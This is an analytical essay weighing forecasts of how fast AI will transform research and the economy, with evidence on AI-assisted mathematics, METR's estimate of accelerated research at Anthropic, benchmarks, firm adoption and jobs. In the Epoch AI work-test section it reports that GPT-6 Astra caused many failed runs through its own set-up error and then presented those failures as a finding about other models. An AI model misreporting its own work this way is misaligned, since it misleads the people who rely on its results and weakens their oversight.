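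The fivefold ceiling depends heavily on the weight given to computing power, however. It falls to about 2.6 if that weight is two thirds instead of a half, and rises to 13 if it is one third. Factories may also be a bad model for AI research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that economists usually estimate this elasticity from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two. Applying it to a thousandfold increase in researchers means extrapolating far beyond that range. The estimates also describe what happens when a firm hires more workers, not when its workers become cleverer or think faster.

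Forethought's best objection is that a company's supply of experiments isn't fixed, because better algorithms reduce the computation each one needs. If a company can train the same model with half the computation, it can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that the informative experiments are those close to the size of the largest models, which grow as fast as the budget. But companies' largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips for a decade, so the number of such experiments must have fallen, and algorithms kept improving anyway. Forethought expects a ceiling of 30 times or more, though it gives only a 10 to 40% chance that software alone could produce the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training computation within a year.

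Direct evidence from AI companies is contradictory. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and chips from 2014 to 2024, as chips became cheaper relative to wages. When they counted all research computing, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that limited computing puts no ceiling on what extra researchers can achieve. When they counted only the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of the largest models, the estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

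The study had 27 data points and had to assume that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing. With so little data, the choice between the two models largely determines the answer.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the problem by asking how much more productive each improvement in AI makes AI research. They measure improvement in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of AI ability on which Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Opus 4.7. By their rough calculation, progress would keep accelerating without more chips or staff if each point made research at least 15% more productive. Models gained 16 points between early 2025 and Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, since 4^(1/16) is about 1.09.

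Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated the gain for the period, though they also think the gain has been rising. For now, this evidence supports Erdil and Barnett's doubts about a runaway process inside one company, but it doesn't show whether those doubts will still hold in 2027.

### A takeoff that is "diffuse and salient"

Erdil and Barnett predict that AI's takeoff will be "diffuse and salient". By "diffuse" they mean that automation will spread across a large share of the economy instead of staying in research. By "salient" they mean that most people will notice it and many will find it disruptive, for example because they lose their jobs. They expect several waves of such disruption over years or even decades before AI causes explosive growth or dramatic medical progress. They therefore expect public opinion to shift profoundly before the largest effects arrive,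 and warn against planning as if it will stay where it was in 2025.

But people may notice a disruption without responding to it well, as Yudkowsky argued to Christiano using the example of Covid. Everybody noticed the pandemic, yet the FDA kept to its slow pace, and rich countries didn't rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of the doses they needed. If he is right, people might not act on the warning that a visible takeoff would give them.

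Later progress has cast doubt on the order of events that Erdil and Barnett predicted. They thought abstract reasoning was the part of research that existing models could most easily automate, but they expected AI to take over a wide range of routine jobs before it mastered the other skills that research needs. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was making better decisions than human researchers in 64% of the AI research choices on which Anthropic compared them. Yet in a survey of more than 5,000 executives that they also cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

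Erdil and Barnett could fairly answer that they were writing about the full automation of research, which hasn't happened either. Their commercial argument has also held up well. AI companies make their money by selling models for everyday work, and You and Bye link the surge in revenue in 2026 to coding agents, which are closer to office software than to an automated scientist. But coding is also much of what AI researchers do, so the product that earned the most from ordinary work was also speeding up research. This makes it harder to say whether AI is automating ordinary work or research first.

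Cunningham and colleagues suggest a reason why research could stay ahead. They distinguish narrow abilities, such as making an algorithm run faster, from the broad ones that most jobs require. A computer can check an improved algorithm automatically, so models can train on such problems without people judging the results. Progress in software and mathematics could become self-reinforcing while messier work lagged behind. They consider this more likely in the near term than a general acceleration, but they add that a narrow system might discover a learning method that soon made it broadly capable.

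Christiano's argument has a different problem, which is that AI may be able to take over AI research before AI revenue reaches $10 trillion. Revenue would have to grow about 76-fold from $131 billion to get there. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025, according to You and Bye. If AI revenue keeps tripling every year, it will take about four more years to reach $10 trillion. Yet the AI Futures Project now expects AI to be able to take over AI research in 2027, when revenue at that pace would be around $400 billion. In 2023, Christiano said the most realistic way for his opponents to be right was for the most powerful AI to arrive before weaker AI had time to transform the economy. If that happens, his revenue test will still favour a slow takeoff when a fast one begins.

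## The view that institutions slow AI's effects everywhere

Kokotajlo and Christiano disagree about where AI's largest effects will begin, but both expect AI to transform the world within years of becoming capable enough. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect this to take decades. They set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but slowly.

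*AI as Normal Technology* predicts slow effects even if AI's abilities advance quickly, and it does not predict that AI will stop improving. For this reason, its companion newsletter of the same name argued that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of the thesis. Only evidence about how people and organisations use AI can count for or against this part of the argument.

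### Four steps from laboratory to economy

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into four steps. Researchers develop a method, a company turns it into a product, people begin to use the product, and organisations (and sometimes laws) change to take advantage of it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan uses software as an example. The method is the large language model and the product is an AI code editor. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, and the last step would be software with "extreme personalization".

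Turning a method into a product is slow when mistakes can cause serious harm. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, needed a few hours of playing against itself to surpass every human at chess. Self-driving cars also improve through repetition, since a better car can drive in harder conditions and collect more useful data. But developing them took more than two decades, because safety limited how much driving could increase from one version to the next.

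Testing can also miss serious faults. A sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a medical software company, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis.

People then need time to learn what a product is good for, even if it is free. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. Both figures predate the coding agents of 2026, but they show why Narayanan and Kapoor object to counting everyone with access to a model as a user.

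Changing an organisation usually takes longest. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little from electrification until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. They also had to give workers more autonomy and change how they hired and trained them.

It is debatable whether AI will have to wait for such a redesign. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the team behind *AI 2027*, argues that people can use a chatbot as a lawyer uses a paralegal, without their employer reorganising anything. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which only about 12% of doctors used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.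 Both figures may be right, because "clinical decisions" is a much broader category. Doctors can evidently adopt AI without waiting for their hospitals, but a doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot still sees the patient, who may not notice any difference.

In a 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor still expect AI to affect jobs slowly, but they don't apply this argument to misuse. An attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI. They think the danger depends on whether a capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society has prepared. A hospital could therefore suffer an AI-assisted cyberattack years before AI changes how it treats patients.

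### Physical work, permits and clinical trials

In 2023 the economist Eli Dourado argued that rules and physical work hold back housing, health care, energy and transport, so AI could transform information work but leave daily life much the same. An AI might draw up plans for a block of flats in an afternoon, but the owner would still need planning permission and builders would still have to lay the pipes. Dourado admitted that he had underestimated online video, but pointed out that he would have been right to predict that it would add little to economic growth.

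Online video may have added more to the economy than the statistics show. Video calls kept many firms working during the pandemic, and people now learn to repair their homes from free videos instead of paying someone, a benefit that national accounts barely capture. Rules can also change under pressure. A country growing at 2 or 3% a year may tolerate slow permits, but it might not if a neighbour had relaxed its rules and was growing at 20%. Even with looser rules, AI couldn't do physical work without robots.

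AI can change research far more than it changes the service that depends on that research. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to reach patients: one year of design and nine of trials and approval. If AI makes design ten times faster, that year shrinks to about five weeks and the total falls to 9.1 years, so patients get the drug only 9% sooner. Even instant design would save just five more weeks. Halving the time for trials and approval would cut the total to 5.5 years, even if design still took a year.

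These numbers are only illustrative. Narayanan and Kapoor also give drug testing as an example of research that AI can't speed up at will. They think societies probably won't, and shouldn't, allow experiments on people to expand rapidly, because such experiments carry risks.

The calculation covers only the wait for a single drug. If chemists designed ten times as many drugs each year, ten times as many might reach patients nine years later, provided there were enough doctors and volunteers to test them. AI might also design drugs that fail less often. Patients could eventually notice a large change, but hardly any of it in the first nine years.

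### Weak links in the whole economy

The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They assume that production requires many different tasks and that plenty of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another. The scarcest tasks, or "weak links", therefore limit total output. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, uses the iPhone as an example. Apple has to design, manufacture, market and sell it, and failure at any stage can destroy much of its value. If a chain has 20 links, making 17 of them infinitely strong may achieve very little.

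Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. Output would be multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of the economy that those tasks make up, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, rather than between labour and machines. Software is about 2% of American output, so unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer with σ at 0.5, and less than 1% richer with σ at 0.3, the value they prefer. They put all the work that could be done remotely on a computer at a third of the economy. With σ at 0.3, even infinite productivity in that work would raise output by less than a fifth, but with σ at 0.75 it would more than triple output. The result therefore depends heavily on how far one task can substitute for another.

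Their full model also lets automation produce new ideas, which lead to more automation, so growth speeds up. The acceleration is very slow because, although machines keep improving at the tasks they have taken over, people still have to do the rest, and people improve slowly. In the January 2026 version, output per person is 4% higher by 2040, and 19% higher by 2060, than it would have been without the acceleration.

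Jones and Tonetti warned that these numbers would change. In the March version, they reduced the gain by 2060 to 13%, and Jones's May slides put it at 15%. These revisions matter less than the assumption that AI will continue the past pattern of automation. In a second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect something in between.

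The historical evidence behind the model is also uncertain. To estimate how quickly machines had taken over tasks, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated them at various dates. In January they jokingly called this the "weak link" in their results. With ChatGPT's estimates, machines in American private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers have at theirs. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

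Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that this reasoning no longer applies once people stop doing the tasks that limit output. Its author expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work around the end of this decade, and the economy to grow at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably do some tasks for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. But their model also produces explosive growth if machines take over every task, so the dispute is largely about when, or whether, that will happen.

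Jones adds that the same weak links that delay AI's benefits may make its harms arrive sooner. Developing a new drug requires every stage to succeed, but an attacker can do great damage by breaking one link, such as the computers that run the financial system.

### Whether AI research can escape these limits

People who hold this view agree with Kokotajlo that AI will change the public's daily life little for some time. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with three of the people behind *AI 2027*. All five expected the world of early 2029 to look basically as it did when they wrote, though the *AI 2027* team has since moved its forecasts earlier. The five also agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it could do virtually everything the best humans can do.

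They disagreed about what would happen inside AI companies. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think a shortage of real-world data could hold it back. In their view, laboratory work alone can't produce an AI that matches the best humans at everything, because it will have to learn from use. All five still agreed that very rapid progress in secret would be dangerous.

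Jones and Tonetti's model can't settle this disagreement because it assumes a single process of automation for both goods and ideas. That assumption rules out the uneven change Kokotajlo expects, in which research becomes much more automated than the rest of the economy.

The main objection to this view is that an AI company automating its own research meets few of these obstacles, because it can take all four steps itself. The AI Futures Project points out that AI companies face little regulation and are very skilled at using AI, and it thinks the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. The policy analyst Dean Ball wrote in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (Hyperdimensional, February 2026) that the leading American AI companies had already begun automating large parts of their research and engineering.

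Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a company can't remove obstacles outside the company by improving its model's design. An AI that designs its own successor still has to wait for the results of a drug trial. This is a good reason to expect slow change in medicine, but it doesn't show that the company itself will remain under control, or that its rivals and its government will keep up with it. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept, in their argument about misuse, that AI can do serious harm without widespread adoption.

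Proponents of this view also doubt that AI research would accelerate without limit. AI researchers tend to concentrate on popular ideas, and the field sidelined neural networks for decades before they became the basis of modern AI.

Some kinds of learning also need experience of the world, as the long development of self-driving cars suggests. The AI Futures Project answers that a teenager can learn to drive in a few months of occasional practice. It argues that self-driving cars took two decades because current AI needs far more data than people do, and that better algorithms could reduce that need. This is possible, but nobody knows how hard such algorithms will be to find.

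A stronger reply is that weak links slow AI research too. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, takes a similar position in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He accepts that AI is making AI research much easier but doubts that this will lead to a fast takeoff. Suppose coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The project then takes 55% as long, so research moves only about 1.8 times as fast. That is close to the doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic, though the match may be a coincidence.

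But this limit weakens quickly as AI takes over more of the work. If AI did 90% of the work ten times faster, research would move 5.3 times as fast, and if it did all of the work, ten times as fast. AI research also has fewer tasks that are hard to automate than the economy as a whole, since it doesn't involve comforting patients or rewiring buildings. Its main bottlenecks are human judgement about which experiments to run and the computing power to run them. Human judgement may not remain a bottleneck for long, and it is unclear how much limited computing power would slow a company down.

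Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, and they expect that if it fails, it will probably fail completely. That expectation seems too pessimistic. Even if an AI company automated its research, a drug designed that same year might still face nine years of trials and approval. Their thesis would then still hold for medicine, at least for a while, despite having failed for AI research.

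## What AI has changed in research, offices and daily life by late 2026

Mathematics has changed more than any other field of research. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it had given about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

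Some of the problems were famous. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems, and a solution to the free group factor problem, open since the 1940s. Another manuscript proved part of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known conjecture about prime numbers. Within two months, in November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the whole hypothesis, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196*.

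If each of OpenAI's 372 families settles one problem, the model succeeded about 9% of the time. That rate is still useful if computers can easily weed out the failures. About 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI still withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

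Ordinary mathematicians use AI too. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) checked all 152 new papers that appeared in two fields over five days in September. In 53 of them (35%), the authors reported using AI for the mathematics itself. Another 85 had no statement about AI, so the true share was probably higher. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* reported that by late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions. Some of that increase may come from authors being more open about using AI rather than using it more. Springer, a large academic publisher, told the editors of De Bie's journal that it would make AI statements compulsory by the end of the year.

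Understanding the new proofs takes longer than producing them. The mathematicians who advised OpenAI called the release the start of a process and said people still needed time to fit the results into existing knowledge, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor expect this sort of delay, though here it comes after the discovery.

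AI's record in mathematics fits the view that AI will transform research first, but it is weak evidence against Erdil and Barnett, who also thought abstract reasoning was the part of research AI could most easily take over. Sciences that need experiments are a better test of the two views.

### Laboratory science

OpenAI used GPT-6.2 to design proteins that should attach to particular targets, which is often an early step towards a drug. *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* (Linford, 2026) reports that 35 of the 322 proteins made in a laboratory attached. That 11% success rate is close to the rough figure for mathematics, but finding the 35 required making and testing all 322 proteins, whereas a computer can reject a bad proof at almost no cost.

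The result shows that a general model can produce useful designs, but finding out how much sooner a laboratory finishes its work would require comparing whole projects done with and without AI. A protein that attaches to its target may still be toxic or break down before it reaches the right part of the body, and chemists can't learn that from the design.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, it acknowledged that speeding up laboratory research depends on AI being able to act in the physical world (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). The company also reported that the model could control robots on tasks it had never been trained for, and that it beat most specialised systems on a test with a simulated two-armed robot.

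AI models showed much less dexterity in another test. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had nine of them write code to control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra came first and completed 61 of its 100 attempts, as Laurente-Ticong reported in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. All nine models could steer the robot around a warehouse, but none got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in total. The main problem was grasping, and when a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had squeezed it between its palms.

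Performance at housework is an imperfect guide to performance in laboratories, many of which already have machines built to handle samples. Better software around a model can also improve results a great deal. In a separate experiment with real robotic arms, the company Robocurve changed how Astra sent its commands without changing the model. Before the change, the arms stood three bottles upright in five of ten attempts, taking a median of 16.6 minutes. With the new controls, they succeeded every time and took four minutes, at less than a tenth of the cost.

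So far, experimental science looks more like the slow process Narayanan and Kapoor describe than like mathematics. AI has improved the ideas that laboratories test, but there is much less evidence that it has sped up the laboratory work itself.

### AI companies' own research

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, but the amount of code is a poor measure of how much research gets done. Even if coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instant, the researcher can finish only twice as many projects, which need twice as much code. Code output could grow tenfold only if people also began writing code that wasn't worth writing before. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, uses a similar argument to question what Anthropic's coding figures imply, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

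METR's own estimate, that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled, avoids this problem because METR measured the models instead of the code. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

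The confidence interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models, as Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The index also consists of tasks with clear answers, and models may have improved more on these than on messier work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

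METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Taken literally, this means that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these answers very weak evidence because employees gave them with little thought and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally faster. If AI made 45% of the work 12 times as fast and didn't change the speed of the rest, research overall would be 1.7 times as fast.

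METR's researchers had not anticipated a substantial acceleration, which is one reason to take their result seriously. Mowshowitz reports this in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and adds that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but found it hard to say exactly how much AI was helping, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

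In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI in 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that the best guide to AI progress is how well a model predicts text after pretraining, before the company teaches it to reason or follow instructions. The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, and lower is better. With natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of L means that the model gave the correct next token (a word or part of one) a geometric mean probability of e^−L. The abilities below come from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

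| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model, after an upgrade | 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to long-standing mathematical problems |
| Expected future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Unknown |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures on how well 13 models predict the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's score to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate, but would take less than one at the new rate.

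This doesn't mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast. GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, had a similar log-perplexity but was a far better model, because OpenAI had made most of its progress in the later stages of training. Mowshowitz points this out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* and therefore thinks the measure misses at least half the picture. The test set is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden bend in the curve comes from how OpenAI took the measurements.

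OpenAI attributes the faster improvement mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, so the two companies may have improved for different reasons. OpenAI's figures are good evidence that progress has accelerated, but poor evidence that AI is the cause.

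New methods can speed up progress without any automation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures of ability and found strong signs of acceleration in three. The best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, when AI could have done little AI research. These models improved two to three times as fast as others. All three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. The fourth, which gave models only five attempts at a coding problem and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. METR's comparison period runs from March 2024 to October 2025, so much of it already includes reasoning models, and their arrival can't explain all of the later doubling.

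Data from everyday work inside AI companies suggest slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looks at the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete with 80% success. On OpenAI's internal work, this length grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's tests would predict. Naam had little or no data from Anthropic, the company where METR found the doubling. Usage figures may also be too low, because people used to splitting up long jobs may never ask a model to do a whole one. Still, a company has to complete real tasks to build its next model, and on those AI appears to be behind the *AI 2027* schedule, even though METR's figure for the speed of research is ahead of it.

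### Epoch AI's work test

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six AI models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, which is research but not AI development. The tasks included designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

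The models were better at coding and data analysis than at work that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' answers that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, although its own mistake in the set-up had caused them.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models analysed a data centre about as well as a contractor would. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, though they roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard tests. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose 17 points within weeks, while OpenAI's did not rise.

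No model met the standard on any task, partly because Epoch removes tasks that AI has mastered. It had already removed one, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

Hong and colleagues think their scores help explain why AI's economic effects have lagged behind its test results. If a model's work meets 65% of the requirements, an employee still has to find and correct the mistakes, so it may save little time. The employer can hand the task over to AI only when the work is reliably good enough. A model could therefore improve from 65% to 90% with little effect on staffing, then replace a good deal of labour as it gains the last few points.

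### Firms and back offices

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. These figures count firms equally regardless of their size or how much they use AI, so a bank that has rebuilt its accounts department around AI counts the same as a bakery whose owner uses a chatbot to write advertisements.

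Profits are a better sign of how deeply companies have adopted AI. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported that AI had affected their operating profit at all, the same share as before. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which nine in ten executives saw no effect on productivity or employment. McKinsey's figure is higher than that result might suggest, but the two surveys asked different questions. Neither suggests that AI has transformed most firms.

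Spending has grown much faster. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, was growing eightfold a year in the part of 2026 for which Todd had data, faster than in either of the two previous years. If revenue multiplies while the share of firms that see any effect on profit stays flat, much of the new money probably comes from firms that already used AI and now use far more of it. You and Bye link the surge to coding agents, which fits this pattern. Other firms may have gained from AI but passed the gains on to customers through lower prices, leaving their profits unchanged.

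*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of where the most expensive models are worth buying. The GDPx test is built around the fields in which Kan and colleagues expect advanced AI to be most valuable, including software, chip design, cybersecurity, finance, law and biology. They deliberately left out government and real estate. They argue that AI's effects are already very uneven and will become more so, because many tasks don't justify the price of Fable 5.2, let alone of its successors. This is the judgement of industry analysts, not a measurement of use. But nearly all their fields involve research or specialist office work, and none involves serving customers at a counter, which is consistent with an adoption gap.

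It is harder to tell how much AI has changed ordinary back-office work such as claims processing and bookkeeping. A cheap model may be good enough for much of this work, so the work could change a great deal while adding little to AI companies' revenue. Judging by the profit figures, this doesn't seem to have happened on a large scale yet.

### Daily life and jobs

More than a billion people use AI. Most use it as a standalone product, to answer a question or draft a letter, and the services they depend on have changed less.

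Better models may not do much to change this. Mowshowitz is enthusiastic about Fable 5.2 for difficult work but expects it to be no better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most household uses. If an older model already wrote good thank-you letters, its successor can't improve them much, even if it can solve open problems in physics. People can therefore have access to a new model on the day it is released and reasonably conclude that nothing has changed.

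People would notice an assistant that could run their errands, but current ones are unreliable. The ShellBench test gave AI agents personal tasks in a simulated world of emails, calendars, receipts and phishing attempts, based on more than 10 million real interactions. The leading agents failed more than a third of the time, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. Even the best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks. In one task, agents overlooked the need to collect a child from school 79.5% of the time, and in another they recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments 40.3% of the time.

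The designers did not test the companies' consumer products, which run on the companies' own software and may do better. But a family can't try an errand such as the school run several times and keep the best result, an option that has helped AI in mathematics.

Many employees use AI at work, but often only occasionally. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees told Gallup that they used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, and 16% said they used it daily. The 53% figure is about twice the Census Bureau's figure for the share of businesses using AI, probably because large firms employ many people and because some employees use AI on their own initiative.

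The effect on employment is less certain. In November, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attributed the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs and described AI as only a possible cause.

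Their caution is sensible. The decline began a few months after ChatGPT appeared, when AI could do very little office work unaided, so at least the early part must have other causes. Firms that hired too many people during the pandemic may have needed fewer afterwards. A gap measured against an old trend also grows each year that the trend fails to hold, whatever the reason. AI may have affected more recent hiring, since the coding agents of 2026 can do work that firms used to give to junior staff, but the total doesn't separate the two periods.

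Even if AI did cause much of the shortfall, that would fit poorly with Erdil and Barnett's expectation that most people would notice automation. Layoffs are identifiable events that may attract news coverage, but a graduate who gets no reply to an application can't tell whether the job went to a machine, to another applicant or to nobody. Automation that leads employers to advertise fewer jobs could therefore spread a long way before most people recognised it.

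### Wide use and deep effects

If each of the 16% of American employees who use AI daily saved an hour in an eight-hour day, the country would save 2% of its working time, about as much as output per hour normally grows in a year. Anthropic employs a tiny fraction as many people, but if METR is right, its models now improve as much in a year as they used to in two. So a popular product can have a modest effect while a much deeper change happens in an organisation too small to show up in national statistics. This supports Kokotajlo's old argument that economic growth is a poor measure of how far AI has come.

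The record also supports the first view on the order of events, at least for AI research and mathematics, which have changed more than hospitals or shops. It gives less support to the idea that these changes would happen out of sight. OpenAI put its proofs on a public website, and Meta's Muse Spark helped mathematicians solve five open problems through an ordinary chat window. But outsiders can't easily see how AI companies speed up their own work, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

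Christiano, Erdil and Barnett were right that companies would sell a long series of imperfect systems and earn enormous sums from them. Erdil and Barnett also expected waves of disruption before AI research accelerated, but the research has already accelerated and the disruption has not clearly begun. They can still point out that Epoch's staff do their jobs better than the models can.

Narayanan and Kapoor have the best record on offices and physical work. Their view fares worst in AI companies, where the people who build a model can also reorganise their work around it. The slow start elsewhere does not guarantee slow change later. If Hong and colleagues are right that employers hand over a task only when a model does it well enough, profits and staffing could stay almost flat while models improve, then change quickly once the models reach that standard.

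## How far companies' internal models run ahead of public ones

In June 2024, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that the models in the company's labs were "not that far ahead of what the public has access to for free". The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO dampens expectations of radically improved AI models* reports that some people had speculated that OpenAI was privately developing something much more advanced.

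Murati was probably right that the gap was small, but the timing made that likely. OpenAI had just released GPT-4o and had only begun training its next frontier models. A company's lead over the public grows while it trains and tests a new model, then shrinks once the model is out. Just before GPT-4 came out in 2023, OpenAI had already had it for about six months, so the gap was larger then.

### Mythos, Model 2 and Astra

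The gap is easiest to measure for Anthropic's Mythos. The company's employees had an early version from 24 February 2026. Outsiders first heard of it on 26 March, when Fortune (2026) reported a leak of Anthropic documents. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, and offered it only to the partners in Project Glasswing and a few dozen other organisations. Mythos Preview itself never went on general sale. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, said the company had never formally planned to sell that version.

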